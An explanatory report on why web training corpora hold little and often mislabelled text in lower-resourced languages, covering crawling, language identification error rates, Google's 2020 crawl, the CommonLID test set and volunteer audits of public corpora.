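# Lower-resourced languages in web training data and the limits of automatic filtering

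## How web text becomes training data, and how little most languages have

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text, most of which comes from the web. Developers of open models usually start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit foundation extends roughly every month. They extract the text from these pages, sort it by language and filter it for training. The result is called a web corpus, and its size is measured in tokens, the units of text that models process, which are often pieces of words. The web has trillions of tokens of English but almost none in most of the world's 7,000 or so languages. The programs that sort the pages also tend to do worst on these languages. A language with little usable digital text is called lower-resourced, however many people speak it.

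### From web page to training corpus

Suppose a newspaper in Kano, in northern Nigeria, publishes an article in Hausa. The article can reach a corpus only if a crawler, a program that visits web addresses and stores what it finds, fetches it. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that one crawl collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks, including 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Common Crawl counts 2.16 billion pages in its October crawl. These crawls are samples of the web. The crawler obeys site owners who ask it to stay away and tries not to overload servers, so the most prominent sites tend to be underrepresented, as Common Crawl warns on its statistics page. It also cuts off very long files, at 5 mebibytes since March 2025 and at 1 mebibyte before that. At this stage, the Kano article can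 be missed, cut short, or stored several times under different addresses.

The crawler stores the page's code, including the menus, advertisements and cookie notices around the article. A text extraction program then guesses which part is the article, and a bad guess drops paragraphs or keeps the menu. For *HPLT 3.0*, a corpus from a European academic consortium, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) had fluent speakers read samples in 23 languages and mark documents with stray menu items, run-together headings or truncated text. Their estimates range from 0–3% of documents in Catalan to 48–75% in Serbian, with Yoruba at 7–16%. Some of that variation comes from differences between readers, because the guidelines left much to their judgement.

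Next, a language identifier, a program that labels a line or page with the language it appears to be written in, has to recognise the article as Hausa. Most identifiers that are fast enough for the web work from short runs of characters. If an identifier has no label for a language, it discards pages in that language or files them under another one, so the choice of identifier limits which languages the corpus can include. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) chose GlotLID for *FineWeb2*, their corpus of more than a thousand languages, because it has labels for 1,880, while the older tools they considered have between 107 and 193.

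Precision and recall measure how well a language identifier works. Suppose an identifier examines 100 pages, 10 of them in Hausa, and labels 8 as Hausa, 6 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of the pages it selected that are in Hausa, is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the Hausa pages that it selected, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The resulting corpus is missing four Hausa pages and contains two in other languages. Researchers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. In this example it is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or about 67%. The identifier also mislabeled 2 of the 90 non-Hausa pages, a false positive rate of 2.2%. The same rate would lower precision far more if the target language made up one page in ten thousand instead of one in ten.

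Language identifiers attach a confidence score to each label, so developers can trade precision against recall by choosing the lowest score they will accept. Using a single cut-off for every language is risky. Penedo and colleagues trained small models on pages kept at different cut-offs and got the best results above 0.8 for Arabic and Russian, but around 0.3 for Swahili. Even that lower cut-off discarded almost 65% of the pages labelled Swahili. The earlier corpus mC4 applied a cut-off of 0.7 to all its languages.

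Many pipelines next apply rule-based filters, which remove a page if it fails any of several fixed tests on features such as average word length, repeated words, or the share of lines that end in punctuation. These filters catch word lists and leftover boilerplate. But a limit that suits English can reject ordinary prose in other languages, because average word length varies from a few characters in Chinese to many in German. FineWeb2 adapts its limits to each language for this reason. Wrongly accepting a page is harder to fix with such rules, because a fluent machine translation has normal word lengths and punctuation and therefore passes.

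Deduplication removes pages that are copies or near-copies of one another. FineWeb2 does this before filtering, though most pipelines do it last. It uses a method called MinHash, which breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 short fingerprints from them, arranged in 14 groups of 8. Two documents count as near-copies if all 8 fingerprints match in at least one group. If *s* is the share of their combined sequences that both documents contain, the chance of such a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 92% for documents that share four fifths of their sequences and about 5% for documents that share half. So if two newspapers print the same agency report, probably only one copy will remain, but a reworked version may well survive beside it.

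Skipping deduplication across crawls also does harm, and much of it can fall on small languages. Oepen and colleagues compared their corpus with its predecessor, which had removed duplicates only within each crawl or collection. Wikipedia supplied at least a quarter of the documents in more than 20 languages of the older version, but in only seven after deduplication across all crawls. On the other hand, keeping one copy of every document gives a page of unique junk the same weight as a good article that many sites copied.

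Some developers then score pages with a trained model called a quality classifier and keep only the top share. The classifier gives higher scores to pages that resemble the examples of good text in its training data. A Hausa sermon or forum thread may score badly because of its genre alone, and polished machine-written text may score well.

Last, the developer mixes the languages. If each is sampled in proportion to its size, the small ones make up very little of what the model trains on. Developers commonly reduce this imbalance by sampling smaller languages more heavily. For example, if one language has 100 times the text of another, sampling by the square root of size lowers the ratio to 10 to 1. The model then trains on each page in the smaller language ten times as often, relative to pages in the larger one, as it would under proportional sampling. This also applies to pages in the wrong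 language that earlier steps failed to remove.

### Few pages, many speakers

Common Crawl publishes the share of each monthly crawl that is in each language. In July 2026, as Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026), in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, report, English had 40.58% of pages, Turkish 1.35%, Persian 0.70% and Arabic 0.65%. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, set the shares for March 2026 beside numbers of speakers. A selection from their 30 languages:

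| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 |
| Maltese | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001 |

Tagalog, a main language of the Philippines, is the clearest case of a language with tens of millions of speakers and little web text. Its share of the 1.97 billion pages in the March crawl comes to roughly 200,000 pages, or one for every 400 speakers. Icelandic has about two pages per speaker. Tamil and Basque have equal shares although Tamil has more than a hundred times as many speakers, but the detector behind these statistics probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Tamil. That problem doesn't explain Tagalog's small share, because Tagalog uses the Latin alphabet.

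Mortazavi and colleagues object to the more common term, "low-resource", because it covers several different shortages. Researchers often call Persian low-resource. One Persian corpus has 72.9 billion tokens, but the language lacks text that people have labelled for particular tasks, such as recognising names in clinical notes. By the definition used here, which concerns usable text, Persian is fairly well resourced.

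All African languages together account for 0.057% of the pages in Common Crawl, a share only slightly larger than that of Basque. Hausa alone has more than 94 million speakers, according to *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a benchmark for speech translation in Nigerian languages. Common Crawl identifies only 28 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. The Common Crawl figures for African languages come from *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), a report by Data Science for Social Impact, a University of Pretoria laboratory that is building models for 40 African languages.

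The Pretoria group pooled the best open African text it could find, from web corpora and Wikipedia among other sources. It began with 26.6 million documents, dropped about 9 million that were too short and a million exact duplicates, and was left with 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages. That is about a quarter of the size of the single Persian corpus above. The text is also very unevenly distributed, with Afrikaans and Kiswahili making up about half of the pool and the five largest languages two thirds. Another 173 languages have fewer than a million tokens each and together make up only 0.1% of the total. Of these, 86 have fewer than ten thousand tokens, which is about the length of a long magazine article.

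FineWeb2 shows a similar imbalance across the world's languages. It lists 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 474 have more than a thousand documents and 203 have at least ten thousand. For 70% of the combinations, more than half of the documents come from sites devoted to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model trained on such a corpus would learn mostly from scripture and encyclopedia entries, and very little from what people write to each other.

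When a language has so little text, a single publisher can also supply a large share of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of state media in web corpora, found that state outlets supply 17.8% of FineWeb2's pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 6.8% in Khmer. Russian has many such pages too, but they make up only 1.0% of its total because there is far more other Russian text.

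### Three reasons for missing text

A language's small share of the archive could have three main causes, and the share alone is not enough to tell them apart. Each cause calls for a different remedy.

A language may have little training data because people never put much text in it online. Burkert and colleagues attribute the Tagalog figure partly to the Philippine web being largely in English, so people who speak Tagalog at home leave little of it there. Better crawling or filtering cannot recover text that was never online, so someone has to write it, record it or digitise it from paper.

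Crawlers can also miss text that is online. They find pages largely by following links, so a small site that few others link to is easy to miss. If a crawler stores only some pages of a multilingual site, it may miss the smaller language versions. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with five languages each on average. Giving crawlers site addresses is a comparatively easy remedy. When volunteers did this for African websites, the number of African pages rose within one crawl.

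In the third case, the text is already in the archive, but it has the wrong label or a filter has discarded it. Data Science for Social Impact cites a Hausa page labelled as Arabic and a Chichewa forum post labelled as English. Anyone who selects pages by label will miss both. Identifiers also mistake text in other languages for lower-resourced ones. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) gives examples of an English newspaper citation about the names of Nigerian states labelled as Dagbani, a language of Ghana, and a list of French hotel ratings labelled as Maltese.

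These examples come from a test set built to measure how common such errors are. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked more than eighty volunteers, mostly language researchers, to mark which parts of real web pages were in their own language. The test set contains 373,230 lines in 109 languages and dialects. *CommonLID* reports how eight identifiers performed on these lines and on older test sets. GlotLID reached an average F1 score of 96.5% on clean, professionally translated sentences and 68.6% on the web lines. The averages cover different sets of languages (204 and 96), so the gap does not reflect messy text alone. Still, none of the eight identifiers reached 80% on the web lines, even when scored only on the languages it had labels for.

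These scores may understate the true losses. Finding Yoruba by reading random web pages would take a volunteer too long, so the volunteers labelled pages that existing identifiers or an earlier corpus had already assigned to their language. The test therefore left out any page that every tool missed. Some volunteers had hardly anything to label, and it is impossible to tell whether their languages have little text on the web or whether the tools cannot find it.

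The Bible pages raise the same uncertainty. For most of the smallest languages, GlotLID was trained only on religious text because no other clean text was available, and earlier work had found that it favours religious pages when classifying web text. Penedo and colleagues give two reasons for the scripture in their corpus: many languages have little else online, and GlotLID learned to recognise them from the Bible. They do not estimate how much each contributes.

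## Google's 2020 crawl: how an accurate language identifier collected the wrong languages

Google researchers met this kind of mislabelling on a very large scale in 2020, when they tried to collect web text in a thousand languages. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) trained identifiers on up to 1,629 languages and tested them on sentences that were not in the training data. The largest identifier had an average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 90.4%, and it scored 97.9% or more on half of its languages.

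The researchers then ran a limited first crawl with 648 languages, which produced very noisy data. To study the errors more closely, they cut the list to 224 languages and ran an identifier for those languages, with a median F1 of 96.8%, on about 100 billion documents. As a safeguard, they had the identifier label every sentence and kept only those whose label matched the most common one in the document.

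For 17 languages, people who spoke the language or a close relative of it then read samples of the collected sentences. The median precision was 5.5%, so in a typical corpus about 19 out of 20 sentences were not in the labelled language. The corpus for Zhuang, a language of southern China, was only 1% Zhuang. The corpus for Divehi, the language of the Maldives, was 98.8% Divehi, helped by a script that no other language uses.

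### Why a tiny error rate ruins a small corpus

The good test scores and the bad corpora are compatible, because precision depends on how common the language is in the text that the identifier sorts. Let *x* be the language's share of all pages, *r* the identifier's recall and *f* its false positive rate. Out of *N* pages, *xN* are in the language and the identifier finds *rxN* of them. The remaining (1 − *x*)*N* pages are in other languages, and it wrongly selects *f*(1 − *x*)*N* of those. Dividing the correct selections by all selections gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

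precision = *xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*)

Caswell and colleagues imagine a web of 100 billion pages, 10,000 of them in the target language, and an identifier with 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01%. The identifier finds 9,900 of the 10,000 pages, but it also selects about 10 million pages in other languages. Just under 0.1% of the resulting corpus is therefore in the target language. On a test set with equal amounts of text in 100 languages, where the target language makes up 1% of the text, the same identifier would have a precision of 99%.

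With recall fixed at 99%, the formula gives these precisions for other values of *x* and *f*:

| Pages in the language, out of 100 billion | *f* = 0.01% | *f* = 0.001% | *f* = 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| 1 million | 9.0% | 49.7% | 90.8% |
| 100 million | 90.8% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

For a rare language, the ratio of right pages to wrong ones is close to *xr*/*f*. Cutting the false positive rate, *f*, to a hundredth therefore helps as much as finding a web with a hundred times more text in the language. Better recall, *r*, barely improves precision. In the first example, raising it from 99% to 100% would add 100 right pages to a corpus with 10 million wrong ones. For half of the corpus to be right, *f* has to fall to about *x*, the language's share of the pages searched, which in that example means one error in ten million pages. Developers can raise *x* only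 by searching a smaller part of the web, such as sites they already know contain the language.

The false positive rate is an average over all the other languages, and the rate for the most common ones matters most. English has about 41% of the pages in Common Crawl. If it had the same share of a web of 100 billion pages, an identifier that mistook one English page in a thousand for Nigerian Pidgin would add 41 million English pages to the Pidgin corpus. Caswell and colleagues therefore recommend reporting false positive rates against major languages, alongside precision and recall.

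The Google team favoured recall by training their identifier on equal amounts of text in every language, so that it would not overlook the few pages that rare languages have. OSCAR, an earlier corpus drawn from Common Crawl, used a stricter identifier trained without this balancing. When the Google team had people check OSCAR's 30 smallest corpora, the median precision was 89%, but the median corpus held only 39 sentences.

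### What was in the corpora

Some of the wrong text was in a widespread language related to the target. Nigerian Pidgin, for example, grew out of English and shares most of its vocabulary. A casual question such as "abeg, you fit help me?" is easy to tell from English, but a formal line such as "Born August 28, 1991" is the same in both. The identifier applied the Pidgin label to an English advertisement for a product with a stronger strap. Because English is so common, such errors can easily outnumber genuine Pidgin text.

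In other cases the identifier had no label for the text's combination of language and script. Kazakh and Kyrgyz appear on the web in both Cyrillic and Arabic script, but the identifier had been trained on them only in Cyrillic. It labeled the Arabic-script pages as Uyghur, a related language that uses the Arabic script, and they made up most of the Uyghur corpus. Penedo and colleagues chose GlotLID for its wide coverage, which leaves out fewer such related languages. But by the formula above, each rare language it covers also adds a label that can be wrongly assigned to text in common languages.

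The identifier mislabeled English text as Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya that has little in common with English, because the two happen to share some letter sequences. It worked from counts of short character sequences, and "essa" was the fifth most common four-letter sequence in its Oromo training text. The English word "essay" contains "essa", along with shorter sequences that are also frequent in Oromo. Pages selling essays to students repeat the word many times, and each repetition added evidence for Oromo. Half of the sentences in the "Oromo" corpus contained "essay" at least three times.

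Much of the rest was garbled characters or web page code rather than language. When software extracts a PDF with the wrong character encoding, it produces strings of accented letters and symbols. About 91% of the corpus for Varhadi, spoken in central India, consisted of such strings. In the corpus for Dimli, a language of Turkey, 93% of the sentences contained fragments of web page code. An unusual script did not always prevent misidentification. The Cherokee corpus was only 16% Cherokee because some Cherokee letters look like Latin ones, and people use them to decorate English text.

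A developer who speaks none of these languages can still find some of the errors with a simple search pattern for web page code or the word "essay". Finding Kazakh in a Uyghur corpus, or English in a Pidgin one, probably takes a reader who knows the languages.

### Word lists and a stronger identifier

The Google team tried two kinds of repair. The first checked the collected sentences against word lists. In the simplest version, the team kept a sentence only if at least 20% of its words appeared in a list of known words in the language, typically about 15,000 words long. Because English sentences about essays contain few Oromo words, this check raised the precision of the Oromo corpus from 5% to 78%. It failed for Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, because the language shares so many words with Hindi.

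For languages with such relatives, the team made short lists of distinctive words. The word "wetin" (what) is common in Nigerian Pidgin and absent from English, so one occurrence is strong evidence that a sentence is Pidgin. They scored words automatically by dividing each word's frequency in the language's training text by its frequency in 7 million random sentences from the web, and lowered the score of words that occurred in the training text of many other languages. A sentence stayed in the corpus if it contained at least one of the top-scoring words. The team published lists of 100 words for about 500 languages, and FineWeb2 later used lists of this kind.

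A longer word list raises recall but lowers precision. For their comparison, Caswell and colleagues chose lists long enough to match at least 90% of the test sentences in each language, so they accepted losing up to a tenth of the good text. The filter probably discards short sentences most often, since they have fewer chances to contain a listed word.

The second repair was a stronger identifier, built on the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It learned from labelled sentences and, at the same time, from the unlabelled text of the noisy crawl, so it had seen what the web looks like. On clean test sentences, the version with 624 languages cut the average false positive rate by 43.5% compared with the original identifier. The next table gives the precision of the collected text, as human readers judged it, for some of the 17 languages:

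| Language | No repair | 20% known words | One distinctive word | Stronger identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oromo | 5% | 78% | 80% | 33% |
| Cherokee | 16% | 95% | 97% | 47% |
| Guarani | 4% | 12% | 44% | 23% |
| Bhojpuri | 4% | 3% | 4% | 83% |
| Swiss German | 2% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Guinea-Bissau Creole | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median of 17 languages | 5.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 71.2% |

The stronger identifier had the best median, but it did much worse than the word lists on Oromo and Cherokee. For instance, it could not reject English written in Cherokee letters. No method worked for Guinea-Bissau Creole, which is related to Portuguese, a widespread language, and to Papiamentu, which the identifier did not cover. The method with the best median would therefore have been a poor choice for several languages.

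The repairs reduced recall only slightly on clean test sentences, where median recall was 98.5% for the known-word check, 92.0% for distinctive words and 98.7% for the stronger identifier. The losses on web text could be much larger, as the team's figures for Ahirani, a language of western India, suggest. Before any repair, 49.1% of the Ahirani corpus was in Ahirani. The stronger identifier removed 86.6% of the corpus, and 96.4% of what remained was in Ahirani. The surviving Ahirani text made up about 13% of the original corpus, so the identifier kept roughly a quarter of the Ahirani, compared with 98.6% of the clean Ahirani test sentences. The samples checked by people were small, so the estimate is rough, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

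A transformer is also slower, because it does far more calculation per sentence than a program that counts character sequences. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues later timed AfroLID, a transformer identifier for African languages, at 66 sentences a second on a laptop, compared with 3,127 for GlotLID. A graphics processor would probably narrow that gap. For its final crawl of 600 languages, the Google team used the faster identifier and the known-word check first, then ran the transformer only on what was left. Outside the 100 best-resourced languages, this last step reduced the collection from 3.2 billion sentences to 600 million. The median corpus among these languages shrank from 970,000 sentences to 100,000, which was still far more than OSCAR's median of about a thousand.

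### CommonLID: testing on real web pages

Caswell and colleagues wrote that identifiers should be tested on a large sample of noisy web text, and that no such test set existed. CommonLID, the volunteer-labelled test set, appeared in January 2026 to fill that gap. To find pages for the volunteers to read, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues ran three identifiers on two Common Crawl releases and took up to 1,000 documents per language from each combination of identifier and release. They added documents from MADLAD-400, a corpus that relied on a different kind of identifier, which made the sample somewhat less dependent on any one tool.

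Many volunteers joined through online hackathons, and anyone who labelled at least 100 documents could become an author of the paper. Only 12.9% of the lines had more than one annotator, and 3.2% of those received conflicting labels. More than half of the conflicts were about which kind of Arabic a line was in. The labels on lines with several annotators therefore look fairly reliable, but most lines depend on one person's judgement.

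CommonLID has 43,189 lines of Uzbek, but 100 or fewer for 31 of its languages and only one for four of them. It has two lines of Nigerian Pidgin, too few to measure the confusion with English that caused so much trouble in 2020. The average scores give every language the same weight, so a mistake in a language with only one line can move an average as much as thousands of mistakes in Uzbek.

The eight identifiers scored as follows. The first F1 column scores a language as zero if the tool has no label for it, and the second leaves those languages out. The speeds come from a separate test on clean sentences.

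| Identifier | Languages covered, of 109 | F1, all languages | F1, covered languages | Sentences per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96 | 60.4% | 68.6% | 3,127 |
| CLD2 | 68 | 49.5% | 79.3% | 43,735 |
| fastText | 74 | 49.3% | 72.6% | 10,867 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 76 | 47.4% | 68.0% | 13,123 |
| FUN-LangID | 86 | 46.4% | 57.8% | 7,237 |
| Franc | 70 | 39.3% | 61.3% | 520 |
| CLD3 | 55 | 34.3% | 66.2% | 2,026 |
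| AfroLID | 23 | 9.2% | 43.5% | 66 |

GlotLID scores highest when coverage counts, but CLD2, which Google released in 2013, scores highest when each tool is tested only on the languages it covers. CLD2 was trained on web pages, while GlotLID's developers used cleaner sources such as Wikipedia and religious texts, which may explain part of the difference. The second column also favours tools that cover only easier languages. When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues combined all their test sets and compared seven of the tools on the 76 languages that all seven cover, GlotLID came first with 91.6%, ahead of CLD2 with 84.7%, though much of the combined text is clean.

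Across 1,351 languages in the combined test sets, GlotLID's average false positive rate was 0.006%. Fijian accounts for about 0.0001% of the pages in Common Crawl. At these rates, less than 2% of the pages labelled Fijian would be in Fijian, even if GlotLID found every Fijian page. For Kinyarwanda, which accounts for 0.003% of pages, the share would be about a third. These figures are rough illustrations, because the mix of languages on the web differs from the mix in the tests, and the page shares come from an identifier that also makes errors.

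Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also asked four of OpenAI's large language models to name the language of about 15,000 samples from the combined test sets. On the 76 widely supported languages, GPT-5, the best of the four, almost matched GlotLID, with an F1 of 91.8% against 93.5%. On African languages it fell far behind, at 66.6% against 90.6%, and its false positive rate was nearly six times as high. GlotLID had an advantage here, because for many small languages both its training text and the test text came from the Bible. OpenAI has since released stronger models. But language models need vastly more computing per line than GlotLID, which makes them hard to use on a crawl of billions of pages.

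### Newer identifiers, old errors

Later developers have aimed more directly at false positives. Meister, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *What Language is This?*, introduced UniLID, which estimates how often each word or piece of a word occurs in each language and picks the language in which a text is most probable. They found that errors were concentrated in languages with little training text. UniLID starts by assuming that all pieces are equally common, and a few thousand sentences change its estimates little. It therefore never rates any text as very improbable in such a language, and wrongly assigns it text from many others. Four languages with more training text, including Scots and Banjar, had a similar problem. Together these groups held 3.8% of the test lines but received 32.5% of the false positives. On CommonLID, GlotLID also wrongly applied the labels Scots and Banjar to an English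 citation about boxing and a list of English football tags.

Their correction rechecks narrow decisions in favour of these languages and, where it can, moves the text to a better-trained runner-up. It lowered the average false positive rate on a test of 1,940 languages from 0.0020% to 0.0018%, compared with 0.0027% for a fastText identifier trained on the same data. But it also takes some genuine text away from the smallest languages. On translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where languages have similar amounts of text, it raised the false positive rate. On CommonLID it raised accuracy from 84.8% to 86.2% but slightly lowered the average F1, from 72.2% to 71.7%. Those F1 scores are not comparable with GlotLID's 60.4%, because Meister and colleagues counted a specific variety, such as Egyptian Arabic, as correct where the volunteers had put only "Arabic".

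CommonLingua, released in April 2026, is aimed at African text. It covers 334 languages, 61 of them African, according to GSMA (2026), the mobile operators' association that developed it with the company Pleias. Developing Telecoms, a trade publication, reports that it scored 83% accuracy and an F1 of 79% on CommonLID, ten points above the leading tools. If the ten points refer to F1, the next-best tool scored about 69%. That is close to GlotLID's score on the languages it covers and well above its score on all 109, so CommonLingua's score probably leaves out some languages too. CommonLingua is small but slow on ordinary processors, at about 20 texts a second. At that speed, one processor would need more than three years to label a monthly crawl of 2.16 billion pages. A graphics processor running at the reported 3,000 texts a second could finish in about eight days.

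Language identifiers still make the kinds of errors seen in 2020. In *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) tested four widely used tools, including GlotLID, on text that is hard to identify. All four scored zero on Kazakh in Arabic script, which had filled Google's Uyghur corpus. On English words with spaces between the letters, three tools scored zero and the fourth 12%. The test also included short sentences that are correct in two related languages. GlotLID labelled 83% of the sentences shared by Czech and Slovak as Czech, and 97% of those shared by Portuguese and Galician as Portuguese. The older fastText tool instead labelled 62% of the Czech and Slovak sentences as Slovak. The Kazakh and the spaced-out English were converted automatically from ordinary text, so those scores show how the tools fail on such text but not how common it is on the web.

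A missing label also caused errors in a recent corpus, HPLT 3.0. Its language identifier had a label for Serbian only in Cyrillic, although Serbs often write it in Latin letters. When people inspected a sample of the corpus's Bosnian, half of it was Serbian in Latin script. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLID-v3*, added a label for Serbian in Latin script. Their new version identified 54% of the Serbian sentences in a set of parliamentary debates, with a precision of 95%, while the old version had identified none.

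They also gave the identifier a label for text that is not language, such as computer code and broken encoding. Earlier versions had to assign such text to some language, and in HPLT 3.0 much of it ended up in Ligurian, a language of north-western Italy. However, the identifier sometimes wrongly applies the new label to colloquial speech with long, unpunctuated sentences.

To raise precision further, Fedorova and colleagues kept only text on which OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID agreed. On three regional languages of Italy, this raised precision to 98.5%, from 96.5% and 97.6% for the two tools alone. But recall fell from about 75% to 69%, and the filter discarded 45% of the Venetian samples. On a set of Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian Twitter accounts, the two tools never agreed, so the combined filter would have kept nothing. The developers of HPLT 4.0 still adopted it because it had the lowest false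 positive rate on the general test sets.

In August 2026, Common Crawl (2026) still described language identification as far from solved. The best tool also varies by language. For 11 closely related varieties of Nahuatl, a Mexican language, Common Crawl reports that researchers reached about 90.6% accuracy and found simple counts of character sequences competitive with transformers. In a test on 40 Somali texts, *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports an F1 of 88.4% for langdetect, an old and simple tool, 82.9% for GlotLID and 14.0% for a fastText identifier. The sample is too small to show whether langdetect or GlotLID is better, but the fastText identifier recognised only 3 of the 40 texts. GlotLID missed 11, which it assigned to unrelated African languages such as Wolof and Kinyarwanda. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages*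 (2026) found no reliable identifier for any of Senegal's national languages except Wolof.

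## The audits: what speakers found when they read the corpora

The corpora from Google's 2020 crawl were not public, but developers were already training models on public corpora built in much the same way. Hardly anyone had read the parts in smaller languages. For *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers from the language technology community read samples from 205 parts of five public corpora, each part covering one language or language pair. In 87 of the samples, less than half of the text was correct, and 15 of those 87 contained nothing usable.

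### A hundred lines per language

Two of the five corpora, OSCAR and mC4, contain single-language web text. The other three contain sentence pairs for training translation systems. CCAligned matches Common Crawl pages whose addresses differ only in a language code, WikiMatrix matches similar sentences from Wikipedias in different languages, and ParaCrawl draws on selected websites.

Together, the volunteers were proficient in about 70 languages. They took a random sample of about 100 lines from each part, or all the lines if there were fewer, and one person labelled each line. A correct line could be a natural sentence, a single word or short phrase, or boilerplate such as "Reference number: 13634". A bad line was in the wrong language or was not language at all. In the paired corpora, a line was also bad if both sentences were in the right languages but were not translations of each other.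 Volunteers flagged offensive and pornographic text separately.

Kreutzer and colleagues wanted an upper bound on quality, so they told volunteers to forgive translation mistakes if most of the meaning came across. They also counted short phrases and boilerplate as correct. In CCAligned's Haitian Creole sample, 56% of the pairs were correct by this standard, but only 8% were natural sentences.

| Corpus | Samples | Correct, average over languages | Correct, average over sentences | Samples with nothing correct | Samples under half correct |
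|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 7 | 44 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 0 | 4 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 1 | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 7 | 11 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 0 | 9 |

The main fault in WikiMatrix was mismatched pairs. On average, 68% were in the right languages but had different meanings. One English sentence named Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK, and its Dutch "translation" named Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. A translation system trained on such pairs may produce fluent sentences with the wrong facts. In CCAligned, 31% of the average sample was not language, and in 11 languages more than a tenth of the sample was pornographic. Among the single-language corpora, mC4 had the most text in the wrong language, at 16%. Much of its "Hawaiian" text was Twi, a language of Ghana that its language identifier had no label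 for.

The volunteers audited at least the ten smallest languages in each corpus, plus others for which they had a speaker. Because this selection was not random, the 87 poor samples out of 205 do not mean that 42% of all the languages in these corpora had poor data.

### Why nobody had noticed

A random sample of a corpus's sentences will come mostly from its largest languages. In mC4, the eight largest languages, all European, contain more than 63% of the sentences, and these are nearly all correct. This is why 93% of sentences can be correct overall when the average across languages is only 72%.

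Suppose a corpus has 9.9 million sentences in one language, 99% of them correct, and 100,000 in another, 10% of them correct. The average over the two languages is 54.5%. But 9,811,000 of the 10 million sentences are correct, so the average over sentences is 98.1%. If every sentence in the smaller language were junk, that figure would fall only to 98.0%.

The developers' own tests could not have revealed a fault in Lingala or Wolof either. CCAligned's developers had people check its matched documents in six languages, including German, Chinese and Arabic, and reported a precision of over 90%. They then tested translation systems trained on the corpus in six European languages. ParaCrawl's developers tuned their filters on five European languages.

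In all five corpora, the sections for languages with more data tended to be better, most clearly in mC4, but there were large exceptions. CCAligned had 1.5 million sentence pairs for Javanese, of which about 5% were correct. It had 5.6 million for Arabic in Latin letters, and the volunteers found none correct. Languages written in a script their speakers seldom use were among the worst, along with many African languages.

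### Data quality and translation scores

Kreutzer and colleagues tested whether worse data went with worse translation, using a 124-language model trained on CCAligned, WikiMatrix and similar data. Twenty-one languages had both an audit score and a score on FLORES, a human-translated test set. The researchers measured the rank correlation between the two scores, which is 1 if both put the languages in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

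For translation into English, translation quality had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct sentences and 0.66 with the amount of data. The correlation was highest, at 0.73, with the product of the two, which is the expected number of correct sentences. For translation from English, the three correlations were 0.32, 0.74 and 0.80, and the 0.32 could easily be chance.

Counting only the good sentences therefore predicted translation quality slightly better than counting all of them. But with only 21 languages, the difference between 0.66 and 0.73 is weak evidence. Languages with cleaner data may also differ in other ways that help a translation system, such as being more similar to English. Showing that cleaning helps would require training models on cleaner and noisier text in the same language.

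### A repair that lost most of the good text

Kreutzer and colleagues tested whether a finished corpus could be cleaned by running a language identifier over the CCAligned samples and deleting whatever failed. They began with CLD3, a fast identifier that counts character sequences, but its average precision was only 40.6%. They then trained a transformer identifier similar to the one in Google's 2020 study, and kept a pair only if both sentences passed.

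In corpora where less than half the text was correct, filtering with the transformer raised median precision from 13.8% to 43.9% but reduced recall by 77.5%. A typical filtered corpus was therefore still more than half bad text and had lost most of its good text.

Precision rose the most for Lingala, a language of the two Congos, from 8% to 80%, and for Oromo, from 2% to 33%, but each corpus lost half of its correct sentences. The Lingala corpus shrank from about 22,000 pairs to 3,000 and the Oromo corpus from about 22,000 to 1,000, which is probably too little to train a useful translation system.

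The Oromo result is based on very few lines. The audited sample had two correct pairs in 100, so losing half of them left one. With a precision of 33%, only about three pairs passed the filter. Even a perfect language identifier would have left many bad pairs in CCAligned, because 29% of pairs in the average sample were in the right languages but wrongly translated.

### Languages that exist only as labels

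Corpora mark each language with a short standard code, such as "sn" for Shona. Kreutzer and colleagues checked these codes too, and added a sixth corpus, JW300, which comes from the Jehovah's Witnesses website. They found 83 wrong or non-standard codes, 70 of them in JW300.

Of the 417 language labels in JW300, 48 are codes for sign languages. The text under these codes is in a widely used spoken language, most often Spanish or English, and none of it is a transcript of signing. The data labelled as English and Zambian Sign Language pairs English sentences with copies of themselves. This probably happened because the original pages had videos with sign language interpretation, and the software that built the corpus used each page's language code to label its text.

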